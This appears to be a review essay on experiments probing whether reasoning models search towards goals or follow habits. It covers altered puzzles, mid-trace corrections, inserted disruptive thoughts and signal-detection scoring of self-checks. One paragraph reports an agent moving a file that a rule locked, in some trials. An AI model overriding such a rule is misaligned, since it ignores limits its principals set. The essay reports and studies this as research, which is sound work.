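*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the same models with thinking mode on and off, using 80 trivial versions of famous puzzles, such as Fibonacci's rabbits with a permanently infertile pair. A judge also read the opening of each response to check whether the model had recognized the altered condition.

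| Model | Correct, thinking off | Correct, thinking on | Took in the condition, off | Took in the condition, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% | 84% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% | 86% | 97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% | 89% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% | 94% | 94% |

With thinking on, the Qwen models recognized the condition more often but answered correctly much less often. In one trace, the model concluded that "permanently infertile" must mean temporarily infertile and produced the Fibonacci sequence. The puzzles cover only ten basic ideas, so a different selection could easily change the exact percentages, and Gemini was an exception to this pattern.

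Jang and colleagues also used a program that rates similarity of meaning to compare each paragraph of a trace with the solutions to the original and altered problems. They then counted the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution. Accuracy held up until that share reached about 40%, then fell sharply. In wrong traces from reasoning models, the share grew as the trace went on. Cutting Qwen3-32B off after 2,000 tokens raised its score on altered AIME problems from 30% to 51%, but lowered its score on the original problems from 73% to 29%.

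This looks a lot like habit, but the models often assumed that the user had made a typing error. A model that decides the user must have meant the famous puzzle is pursuing a goal, though the wrong one. Adding a note that the problem contained no typos raised Qwen3-32B's score on the altered AIME problems to 43%, so this assumption may explain some of the failures. The gain is uncertain because there were only 34 problems.

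### Changing the task partway through

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, inserted corrections to the problem into unfinished reasoning traces, for example that a jury awards scores from 1 to y instead of 0 to y. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. In about 80% of the new errors, the model expressed doubt about the correction and continued with the original problem. Adding a sentence in the model's own voice to say that the update really came from the user removed the problem on the easier mathematics sets and reduced it on AIME and programming tasks. Many of the models could apparently adapt once they accepted the change. With the added sentence, OpenAI's GPT-OSS also kept its accuracy on programming tasks even after late corrections, using at most 110% of its usual reasoning, which suggests that it reused earlier work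 instead of starting over.

These corrections change the facts of the problem. *SteerSearch* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) changes the question instead. Its models look things up while they reason, and the user asks a new question before they have finished with the last one. For example, a model might have found that Louis Dunbar played for the Harlem Globetrotters when the user asks how many countries that team has played in. Models trained only on fixed questions sometimes found the evidence for the new question and then answered the old one. A small Qwen2.5 model trained only on fixed questions got 11% of the final questions right, and one trained with interruptions got 31%. For a Qwen3 model, the figures were 37% and 45%.

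The controls make it less likely that the interruptions caused the low scores. The two models trained on fixed questions scored 17% and 34% when they saw all the questions at the start, about the same as with interruptions. Both scored much higher on the first question alone (55% and 62%), but that question is easier than the last, so these scores don't show that the models could have answered the last one from scratch. Much of the difficulty may come from following a chain of questions, even without interruptions.

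*SteerSearch* comes closest to measuring what happens to the steps. After each new question, Thakur and colleagues took the model's last passage of reasoning and its first search query, and used a similarity program to test whether they were closer to the user's requests from before or after the change. Among models trained with interruptions, the reasoning stayed closer to the old requests in 15.3% of cases for Qwen2.5 and 6.5% for Qwen3. An extra reward for moving towards the new question cut these to 3.6% and 4.8%. The reward used the same similarity program as the measurement, though, so the model may have learned partly to repeat the words of the new question, for example by mentioning the Globetrotters' tours without helping to count the countries.

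*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a more direct result. A rule either locked a file, forbidding an agent to move it, or left it unlocked, and moving the file helped with the task only when it was unlocked. Acting without reasoning, the agent moved the locked file in 17 of the matched pairs and the unlocked one in 4, so it moved the file more often when doing so didn't help. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 and the unlocked one in 37. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 39. The written reasoning therefore changed with the rule and affected what the agent did. But a rule about one file is still a cue, and a learned routine such as "check for a lock, then move" would give the same result.

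Some benchmarks for agents also change the goal. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), web-browsing agents did most of their adapting within about ten actions of the user's new request. *SWE-Shift* (2026) has 120 scenarios in which a programming task changes while the agent works, and some of these changes revise the goal. Such benchmarks mainly measure whether the agent eventually does the new task. None of the studies in this section combines holding the materials fixed, changing the goal partway through, and labeling each later check and subgoal by the goal it serves.

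### Separating the goal from the ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a propensity to use one's abilities towards a given goal. Their formula compares three expected scores:

$$GD = \frac{E[R_{\pi}] - E[R_{\text{random}}]}{E[R_{\text{full}}] - E[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

Here R_π is the model's actual score, R_random the score from random actions, and R_full the score it would get by making full use of its abilities. To estimate R_full, they test the model on each part of the task separately and simulate what those skills would achieve together. (Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a different definition, based on whether behaviour looks nearly optimal for many sparse reward functions, but tested it mostly in toy settings.)

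In one task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and can take any number of noisy measurements first. A random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17.5 cm. Suppose the model measures well enough to reach 17.3 cm on average, but the towers it builds average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15)/(17.3 − 15), or about 0.65.

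Most of the eight models scored below 1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it only had to report the height. Few studies count an intermediate step under two different goals like this. Taking fewer measurements led most models to build worse towers, although it could be sensible, since a block that measures 5 cm doesn't need measuring again if the aim is a tall tower. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but continued to take only one.

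A score of 1 wouldn't rule out a routine. Everitt and colleagues note that counting a model's measurements can't separate habit from deliberation, because models sometimes get stuck repeating an action. They also couldn't test reasoning models systematically, because those models kept making up the environment's replies. The formula is still useful for the number puzzle. If a model finds 32 in 90% of fresh attempts and in 60% after a late change of goal, and random play almost never finds it, the model is using about two-thirds of its ability.

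Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, changed the reward attached to success and left the task alone, which is close to what experimenters did with the salt-deprived rats. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and fitted a ranking that predicted 94% of further choices. Then they asked for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who couldn't see the outcome compared the results in pairs:

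| What the prompt changed | How often that version won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| A harmful outcome instead of no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The other two show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. So a model's choices between outcomes don't reveal what it will work harder for, at least when the promise comes from a fictional sponsor it may not believe in. Better writing after an appeal to effort is weaker evidence of goal-directedness than it seems, because such appeals probably precede better writing in the training text. The judges read only finished work, so the study doesn't show whether the models planned or checked differently.

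### Would a good imitator pass?

As with the chatbots made "anxious" by stories, a model might write "32 − 25 is 7" only because similar lines tend to follow similar targets in its training text. This is a good objection to changing the target early, and to using any goal that appears often in training, such as "find the simplest solution".

The objection that the model may only be imitating familiar text has less force when the goal is to come close to 31 without hitting it, because the most familiar continuation is then wrong. It is weaker still if the model gets that goal after writing "25 + 6 = 31", when most of the text leads towards hitting 31. An imitator could still pass, but it would have to work out which steps suit a goal it has rarely or never seen, which is most of what "search" means.

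Mid-trace goal changes won't stay unfamiliar to models, though. Thakur and colleagues trained on them, and note that ChatGPT already lets users redirect a response while the model is writing it. A model trained this way may have learned a habitual response to the words "the target is now". An unusual goal therefore matters more than the timing of the change, and someone has to check that the goal is unusual in the model's training data. For most models only the developer can do that, but anyone can search the training data of fully open models such as OLMo.

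## Putting an unexpected obstacle in the reasoning

A researcher can also leave the goal unchanged and put an obstacle in the model's reasoning. If the model is searching, it should find another way to the same answer, even when the obstacle is unfamiliar. A routine triggered by cues shouldn't be able to do this.

### How to disturb a trace

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Let the model solve a problem and keep its trace.
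2. Cut the trace at a chosen point.
3. Add something there, such as a mistake, some noise or a thought about another subject.
4. Let the model continue several times and see how often it still gets the right answer.

The chain of thought has to stay open at the end of step 3 so the model has a chance to recover. The inserted text differs from the model's own writing only in content and style.

Von Recum and colleagues give some examples from a distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The model had to find a two-digit number N that, with a 5 written in front of it, becomes 12 less than nine times N (500 + N = 9N − 12, so N is 64). They inserted different sentences about 30% of the way through its reasoning.

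| Inserted text | What the model wrote next |
|---|---|
| A false fact about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9 | Rejected it and went back to the equation in the problem |
| A sentence about slavery and the US Constitution | Noted that this was about the Civil War and that its problem was about a two-digit number |
| The start of a thought about bias in machine learning | Gave an example about facial recognition, then noted that it had gone off track |

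All three responses include "wait", but the text after it fits the particular disturbance, which we wouldn't expect from verbal habit alone. In the third, the model followed the new subject for a while before returning to the problem.

### Small disturbances

Von Recum and colleagues tested nine open models on 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine had solved. They cut each model's own trace near the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% marks and disturbed it in one of seven ways. Two are harmless: adding a correct step by another model, and paraphrasing everything the model has written so far. Two add noise, either random characters scattered through the latest step or a Wikipedia paragraph in its place. The other three add a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or the opening sentence of a thought on an unrelated topic. The model then continued the trace eight times, and it counted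 as robust if at least five of the answers were right.

Most models recovered almost completely from nearly every disturbance. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst, and early disturbances did more harm than late ones. Results were similar on science and logic problems. On the logic problems, the researchers also inserted up to five wrong steps in a row, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning after each. QwQ-32B answered 99.8% of problems correctly after one wrong step and 99.1% after five. The distilled 7B model fell from 94.2% to 84.9%, and the 1.5B model from 63.4% to 45.6%.

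None of the seven conditions leaves the trace unchanged, so some of the remaining errors may have nothing to do with the disturbance. For example, a small model can solve a problem once by luck and fail on the next attempt. The closest condition to a control inserts a correct step from another model, and scores after it were similar to scores after a wrong step, so a single wrong step does little damage to most of these models.

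Recovery can still be expensive. After a wrong step, QwQ-32B's reasoning was 16% longer than in its original trace, and after a Wikipedia paragraph it was 167% longer. For the 1.5B model, the Wikipedia paragraph added 665%. (Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote between four and seven times as much as before after every kind of disturbance, including a correct step, so something other than the disturbance was probably responsible.)

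The doubt classifier flagged 15.3% of sentences at baseline. This share rose after a disturbance, most of all after noise and misleading text, and returned to baseline within about five sentences. Doubt was slightly more common in traces that ended in the right answer. Goal-directed search would produce a short burst of doubt after a disturbance, but so would a routine triggered by text that doesn't fit.

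### What paraphrasing does to doubt

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. The classifier flagged 7.6% of the sentences the model wrote afterwards, about half the usual rate and close to the 6.8% in the rewritten text. Seven of the nine models also wrote 22% to 62% less, and paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other disturbance.

This is the study's best evidence of habit. The paraphrases kept the problem, the goal and nearly all of the content, and GPT-5.1 judged 93 of 100 sampled mathematics paraphrases equivalent to the originals. A model that checks because the problem calls for it should check about as much when the wording changes. These models seem to express doubt partly because the preceding text is full of it. The paraphrases came from an ordinary instruction-tuned model, and Tsui found that ordinary instruction data seldom contains words such as "wait".

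The drop in accuracy after paraphrasing is harder to interpret. Paraphrasing replaces the whole trace up to the cut, while the other disturbances change only the latest step, so the amount of unfamiliar text might cause some of the drop. Paraphrasing could also remove a "maybe" that marked a question the model still had to settle.

### When "Wait" helps

On the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues also tried adding "Wait" right after the disturbance. At the 10% mark, this raised the share of problems on which the models were robust by 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points for most disturbances, but by 20.5 points after an unrelated thought. When the same thought came at the 90% mark, there was room for a gain of only 6.7 points.

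The 20.5-point gain from adding "Wait" means that the models had been failing on at least a fifth of these problems without it. They often failed to recover from an unrelated thought early in their reasoning, even though it was only one sentence long and they had solved all the problems before.

### Starting on the wrong question

Much longer thoughts, placed even earlier, can make recovery rare. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, began the chain of thought with an unhelpful passage, before the model had written anything. They used five sets of questions in mathematics, science and programming, and four kinds of passage:

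- **Uninformative:** filler such as "let me break this down step by step", with nothing about the problem.
- **Irrelevant:** reasoning about a different question, for instance one on photosynthesis.
- **Misdirecting:** reasoning about a slightly altered question. In one example the model has to find p(8) for a polynomial of degree 5, and the passage correctly finds p(6) for a similar polynomial of degree 3.
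- **Incorrect:** reasoning about the right question that ends in a wrong answer.

The irrelevant and misdirecting passages were tested at full length and cut to 10%, 33% or 66%. All four kinds of passage lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek's distilled models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy, which would reduce a score of 75% to 6%.

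The larger models could recognise an irrelevant passage almost perfectly when asked whether it dealt with the given question, but they still followed it when it appeared in their own reasoning. When irrelevant passages were cut to 10% of their length, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Yang and colleagues found that larger models also did no better, or did worse, in two other families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep. A larger model is better at continuing a text in the way it began, which may be a disadvantage when the text begins with an irrelevant passage.

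They then read 30 of the 70B model's successes and 30 of its failures with these short irrelevant passages. In 16 of the successes, the model noticed during its reasoning that it was working on the wrong question. In 9 it returned to the right question only when writing its final response, and in 5 it was right by chance. In 28 of the 30 failures, it continued the inserted line of thought. Thirty is a small sample, but if the true share were 80%, 28 or more such cases would occur only about 4% of the time.

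In 29 of the 30 failures, the model had at least one "aha moment". It stopped to reconsider whether its current line of reasoning was sound, but never whether it was answering the user's question. So an apparent insight is poor evidence that a model is keeping track of what it was asked to do.

The model may have been checking usefully towards the wrong goal, so these failures don't show that the checks did nothing. The checks depended on the question the trace seemed to be about, but not enough on the question in the prompt, which the model could still read.

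Telling the model in the prompt to look for mistakes and correct them changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect and full-length misdirecting passages and by 2 to 13 points for the others. Many of the full passages end with a final answer, so the added sentence probably helped mainly by keeping the model from stopping there. Even with the added sentence, accuracy after those passages was only about half what the models scored without an inserted passage.

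### Why the two studies disagree

Von Recum and colleagues point out that Yang and colleagues never use the model's own chain of thought, and compare the set-up to an attack on the prompt. The criticism is fair if the aim is to learn how models handle their own mistakes. But the studies also differ in how much text they insert, how early they insert it, and which problems they use.

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, help to separate these differences by interrupting each of 15 open models with text that model had written about another question. They inserted a passage a fifth as long as that other trace, either at the start or after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the original reasoning.

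| | Yang and colleagues | Von Recum and colleagues | Li and Goyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own reasoning before the disturbance | None | 10% to 90% of its trace | 0% to 80% of its trace |
| Amount of foreign text | 10% to 100% of a trace, apart from filler | Usually one step | 20% of a trace |
| Mathematics problems | Solved or not | Solved by all nine models | Solved by all 15 models, or chosen for each model |
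| Result | Losses of up to 92% | Mostly near-complete recovery | 74.9% recovery on problems all models could solve |

Interruptions at the very start of the reasoning did the most harm, clearly more than those at the 20% mark. Models usually open by restating the question, so Li and Goyal repeated the test with the first paragraph of the original trace left in place. Average recovery then rose above 83.5% for 13 of the 15 models. That paragraph adds no information to the prompt, so a model that kept track of the user's goal wouldn't need it. Apparently these models follow the goal much better when they have recently written it down themselves.

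The choice of problems also affects the recovery rate. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that even their weakest model could solve, which are easy for the stronger ones. In Li and Goyal's results, average recovery was 74.9% on mathematics problems that every model solved in all eight attempts, and 53.8% on problems chosen separately for each model. All 15 models did worse on the separately chosen problems. These are harder on the whole, so some of the difference may be ordinary failure on a second attempt.

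The length of the interruption probably explains much of the rest. QwQ-32B recovered almost perfectly from a single wrong step but only 79.7% of the time from Li and Goyal's longer interruptions, even on the easy problems. Nobody seems to have varied length, position and difficulty together on the same models, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

The studies also differ on whether larger models recover better. They did in von Recum and colleagues' tests, but they recovered worse from Yang and colleagues' short irrelevant passages. Li and Goyal found little relation between recovery and ability. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest mathematics scores of their 15 models but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time.

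Training seems to explain some of this. Li and Goyal fine-tuned small Qwen models on traces from three teachers with similar scores, using only traces that ended in the right answer. The students of AM-Thinking-32B were worse at recovering than the other students, like their teacher. Reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics problems then closed the gap. Li and Goyal suggest that reinforcement learning gives a model practice with its own failed attempts, while imitation shows it only successful ones. The training included no inserted thoughts about other questions, so what the models learned carried over to an obstacle they hadn't practised on. Goal-directed search would carry over in this way, but so would a broad learned routine such as "if this doesn't fit, go back to the question".

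### Wrong sums in someone else's working

*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tests more recent and much larger models. Many are closed, so the experimenters couldn't edit a hidden chain of thought. Instead, they gave each model a grade-school problem with a partial solution and asked it to finish. Each of the 13 models did 100 problems for each of five kinds of change to the solution.

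A wrong sum lowered accuracy the most, by 18 points on average. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and then gives away half of his buttons. The partial solution contained the error 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Five smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini, lost between 25 and 58 points. None of the other eight lost more than 8 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each gained one.

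The larger models corrected errors in different ways. Gemini 3 Flash called one wrong sum a typo and explained the correction. Given the same error, Mistral Large wrote that it would review the partial solution and then produced the right figures without mentioning what was wrong, so a count of explicit corrections would miss this case.

Some other changes had little effect. Adding irrelevant remarks to a correct solution, such as the year a character was born, lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on average, which is another reason to think that irrelevant text does the most damage when it replaces the start of the reasoning. Leaving out steps lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, and attributing a false sum to the problem's author lowered it by 2.8. Converting correct results to different units, such as from minutes to seconds, lowered it by 8.6 points, but many of the questions didn't specify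 a unit, so some of those answers were arguably right.

A disturbance in the reasoning can change how a model interprets the problem. In one failure, someone does 30 squats and plans to add 5 each day. The partial solution correctly reaches 45, then adds that the author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B avoided the false sum by assuming that the daily increase must itself grow by 5. It therefore solved a different problem and answered 60.

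Aravindan and Kejriwal included the working in the request. Tsui's comparison suggests that models correct mistakes more readily when the mistakes appear to be someone else's, so these results may overstate how well the same models would handle a wrong sum in their own reasoning.

### Failing twice in the same way

A model's own failed attempt is also an obstacle if something tells the model that it failed. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each new question had to have a tempting wrong answer, a single right answer and simple arithmetic, and could not copy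 an existing test question.

Three language models judged each question and rejected it if any of them found a fault. The model that wrote the question then explained what had gone wrong, wrote itself some advice and tried again. Of the 256 first attempts, 59 (23%) were valid, and the average share of valid questions rose to 44% after the second round.

Weatherhead and colleagues report that 85% of reflections repeated the original kind of failure. That figure counts only second attempts that also failed, of which 484 out of 567 were repeats. A few kinds of failure were very common, so many repeats would occur even if the second failure were unrelated to the first. Shuffling the failures at random still gave a repeat rate of 74.7%. The actual rate was only about 11 points higher, though that difference is too large to be chance. The judges also agreed only moderately with human raters (kappa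 0.54).

Other results suggest that the written reflections did little. Simply trying again worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice, although a full explanation of the failure worked somewhat better. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that a well-known riddle about lily pads wasn't part of the test, although it is, and then proposed it. When told that the question had failed, the model defended the riddle and proposed it again. Weatherhead and colleagues note that models can list the existing questions when asked, so they had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it.

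The five reasoning models gained about as much from reflection as the other three, around 22 points. A separate comparison in the paper shows smaller gains and a slight disadvantage for reasoning models, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The experimenters told all eight models to reflect in a separate step, so the study is better evidence about whether models can use criticism than about a "wait" in the middle of a trace.

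### What counts as a novel obstacle

Recovery is evidence of search only if the obstacle is novel. An obstacle is novel if the model had little or no practice with anything similar in training, and if no stock response gets past it. A stock response is one that works regardless of the particular goal, such as "ignore that and carry on". The model must also be able to solve the problem when the prompt describes the obstacle from the start.

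| Obstacle | Unfamiliar from training? | Stock response that works |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sum or false fact | No, models often make and correct such mistakes | Work it out again |
| Random characters or a Wikipedia paragraph | Probably | Ignore it |
| Unrelated thought | Probably | Go back to the question |
| Slightly altered question | Partly, since models sometimes misread questions | Read the question again |
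| Rejected test question | Partly, since models often revise their work on request | Try again, which works some of the time |

None of these fully qualifies, so the successes in these experiments do little to show whether a model is searching or following a good routine. The failures are more useful. If a stock response would be enough and the model doesn't produce it, as in 28 of the 30 failures that Yang and colleagues read, then its checking falls short of search in that setting, and even the routine is missing a cue.

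A novel obstacle is easy to invent. Suppose a model has the numbers 4, 6, 7 and 25 and a simulated calculator, and must make it display 31. The model enters 25 + 6, but the plus key is faulty and always gives one less than the true sum, so the calculator displays 30. Repeating the sum or rereading the question doesn't help, and the other obvious solution, 4 × 6 + 7, also gives 30. The model has to work out what the fault is and then enter 25 + 7, which would give 32 on a working calculator but gives 31 on this one.

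A control group would get a working calculator, and another group would be told about the fault at the start, to show whether the model can solve the puzzle at all. Puzzle books include problems about broken calculators, so the experimenter would also need to search the training data for this kind of fault or invent a stranger one.

### Recovery in long tasks

Agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps, run into obstacles all the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation organisation METR, that models are quickly getting better at this kind of work and that agents now finish software tasks lasting many hours. Epoch AI explains in *METR Time Horizons* that these hours are the time a skilled person would need; the agent may take more or less. It's hard to see how an agent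 could finish such long tasks without recovering from mistakes, including some that its developers never anticipated.

But an agent has a lot of help in recovering from a failure. When its code fails, it gets an error message, often with a line number, and it can rerun the tests, undo a change or start over. A model that wrote "wait" at random could still finish many tasks if every failed test sent it back to the code. To measure what the reconsideration adds, a researcher could save the agent's whole state just after an unfamiliar failure and restart it many times from there. In half the runs, the researcher would replace any passage of reconsideration with filler of the same length. If the agent recovers equally often in both halves, the error message and the tests account for its recovery.

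## Measuring whether checks catch errors

Most checks occur in traces that nobody has altered, where the answer being checked may be right or wrong. A good check makes the model change wrong answers and keep right ones, so researchers can score checks by counting how often the model changes each kind of answer.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

Suppose two models each produce 1,000 candidate answers, of which 800 are right, and then check them all.

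| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers revised (hit rate) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 18 of 200 (9%) |
| Right answers revised (false-alarm rate) | 8 of 800 (1%) | 70 of 800 (8.75%) |
| Answers left unchanged | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| d′ | 2.1 | 0.0 |

The last row is the standard measure from signal detection theory, pronounced "d prime":

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

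The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.01) is about −2.33. For model A, d′ is −0.25 − (−2.33), or about 2.1. For model B, it is −1.34 − (−1.36), which is practically zero.

d′ uses z because a model can raise its hit rate just by revising more of all its answers, right or wrong. The theory assumes that each answer produces an internal signal of being wrong, that this signal is stronger on average for wrong answers, and that the model revises when the signal passes a threshold. Then d′ is the distance between the two averages, wherever the threshold lies. A model that revises 84% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones has a d′ of 2, and so does a model with a higher threshold that revises 50% of wrong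 answers and 2.3% of right ones.

Models A and B both keep 91.2% of their answers after checking, although A's checks are good and B's are useless. A high share of confirmatory checks therefore doesn't show whether a model is searching or following a habit. Even a perfect checker would confirm 80% of these answers, because 80% were correct initially, and it would confirm 95% if 95% had been correct.

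What checking does to accuracy also depends on how many answers were right at the start. If a is that share, c the share of wrong answers that become right and f the share of right answers that become wrong, the gain is:

$$\text{gain} = (1-a)\,c - a f$$

Model A's accuracy rises by up to 7.2 percentage points, if every revision of a wrong answer produces the right one. Model B's falls by at least 5.2 points. If 80% of answers are right before checking, checking raises accuracy only when c is more than four times f, and if 95% are right, c has to be more than 19 times f.

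False alarms do less harm when the model can retry a rejected step. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, analysed a simplified model that retries each rejected step, without limit, until an attempt passes. They proved that checking raises this model's accuracy if and only if the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 80% of the time. Without checking, it solves 11% of problems. With model A's rates, 87% of the steps that pass are right and it solves 24%, while with model B's rates its accuracy barely changes.

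### What eight models did after their first answer

Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models. Over 90% of the stretches of text between successive candidate answers were confirmatory, and for most models under 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. These percentages combine checks of right answers with checks of wrong ones, so they aren't hit or false-alarm rates.

The accuracy figures give a lower limit on how many errors the models fixed. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's first answer was wrong in 18.8% of cases and its final answer in 15.3%. It therefore corrected at least 3.5 of the 18.8 percentage points, or about 19% of its wrong first answers, and more if it also changed some right answers to wrong ones.

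| Model | First answer wrong | Final answer wrong | Errors corrected, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.8% | 15.3% | 19% |
| Magistral-Small | 18.0% | 15.0% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.7% | 17.6% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 10.9% | 9.4% | 14% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 21.2% | 18.8% | 11% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 20.2% | 18.6% | 8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.5% | 35.6% | 8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.7% | 34.9% | 7% |

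This is less bleak than "under 2%" sounds, because the extractor counts every restatement of an answer as another confirmation.

The table also gives a lower bound on d′. When most first answers are right, accuracy can rise only if the model fixes a larger share of its wrong answers than it spoils of its right ones. Across every possible number of spoiled answers, d′ is at least 1.4 for Qwen3-8B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-R1-0528, but the lower bound is only a little over 0.5 for the two weakest models. So the text after the first answer, taken as a whole, does distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which is evidence against mere verbal habit.

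Extraction errors could inflate these figures, since the extractor sometimes mistakes an intermediate value for an answer and the model then appears to correct itself. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a detector found a first candidate answer, and made the model respond. Average accuracy fell 3.8 points, from 84.7% to 80.9%, close to the 3.5 points suggested by the extracted answers. On MATH-500, the extractor counted 7.8% of first answers as wrong, but stopping the model left only 5.6% wrong, so some of the apparent errors were probably misreadings. With its full reasoning the model got 2.6% wrong, which suggests that more than half of the real errors on this easy benchmark disappear after the first answer.

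A hit rate above the false-alarm rate doesn't prove that the model detected errors, either. Suppose a model always solves half of its problems and solves each of the others 50% of the time, and it "checks" each answer by starting again and taking the new one. Half of its wrong answers become right, while only a sixth of its right answers become wrong, because most of those came from the easy problems. That gives a d′ of about 1 without any error detection. But this kind of check leaves accuracy unchanged at 75%, whereas the eight real models became more accurate. They must have been choosing between answers somehow, perhaps by finding mistakes and perhaps just by preferring the most frequent answer.

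### Checking most where errors are rarest

If a model checks because it might be wrong, it should check more on harder problems. Six of the eight models instead produced more candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 than on the much harder AIME. Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 candidates on MATH-500 and 4.3 on AIME 2024. The exceptions were gpt-oss-20b and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

This looks like a habit that starts whenever an answer appears, but the token counts make that less clear. Qwen3-8B spent about 3,700 tokens after its first answer on AIME 2024 and 2,300 on MATH-500. Its checks on the hard problems were therefore fewer but longer, since re-deriving a hard result takes more tokens than repeating an easy sum.

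*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same pattern for checks of intermediate results, which come before any candidate answer. GPT-5 labelled each step of traces from four models. Reflective steps often made up a third or more of the total, and their share was highest on MATH-500 for every model. Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks only confirmed what the model had already written. The base rate matters here too. If 95% of intermediate results were right, a perfect checker testing them at random would confirm 95%.

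Better evidence of waste comes from their attempt to predict which rechecks would be useless. They stored past rechecks by the same model and looked up similar cases whenever a new one began. If those had nearly always confirmed the result, they inserted a short text telling the model to move on. This saved up to 20.3% of the tokens at about the same accuracy. The context of a recheck evidently contains enough information to identify many of the pointless ones, but the models start them anyway, as a routine with overly broad cues would.

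### What training improves

The same eight models might have learned to check well from training on traces full of checks. Kang and colleagues tested this by cutting off correct traces after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned two ordinary models on each of the resulting datasets, which all had 28 million tokens. Models trained on the longest traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Only 0.3 came from the extra 5,636 tokens of reflection per trace.

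Training on examples of successful correction didn't help either. Another experiment varied the share of problems whose training trace contained a corrected error, from 0% to 100%. The chance that a wrong candidate was followed by a right one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no trend as that share rose. The models apparently copied the form of correction without getting better at finding errors.

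Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in the two models tested before and after it. First answers improved by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter model, while the contribution of later reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively. The reflection figures slightly understate any improvement in checking, because a model with better first answers has fewer errors left to catch.

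In very small models, researchers can compare every check with the truth. Yu and colleagues trained transformers with 4 and 16 million parameters to multiply integers and mark each of their own steps as right or wrong. After reinforcement learning, the models rejected fewer right steps but accepted more wrong ones. In signal-detection terms, training had mostly moved the threshold for marking a step as wrong. This is probably because rejecting a right step wastes some of a limited budget, and moving the threshold is easier than improving a model's ability to tell right steps from wrong ones. These models don't use language, so whether R1's training had the same effect is an open question.

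### Why traces with a change of course do worse

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro reach a harsher conclusion than Kang's team. They trained small Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning and collected over a million traces at successive stages of training. The tasks were MATH-500, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-car puzzle. About 6.3% of the traces contained a shift. For the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, traces with a shift gave the right answer 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for traces without one.

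Most of that gap comes from differences in difficulty between the tasks. About 83% of the shifts occurred in Rush Hour, where the model solved almost no puzzles with or without a shift. Even if shifts had made no difference within any of the three tasks, traces with a shift would have been right only about 5% of the time. With so few correct answers, the Rush Hour results can't show whether reconsidering helps.

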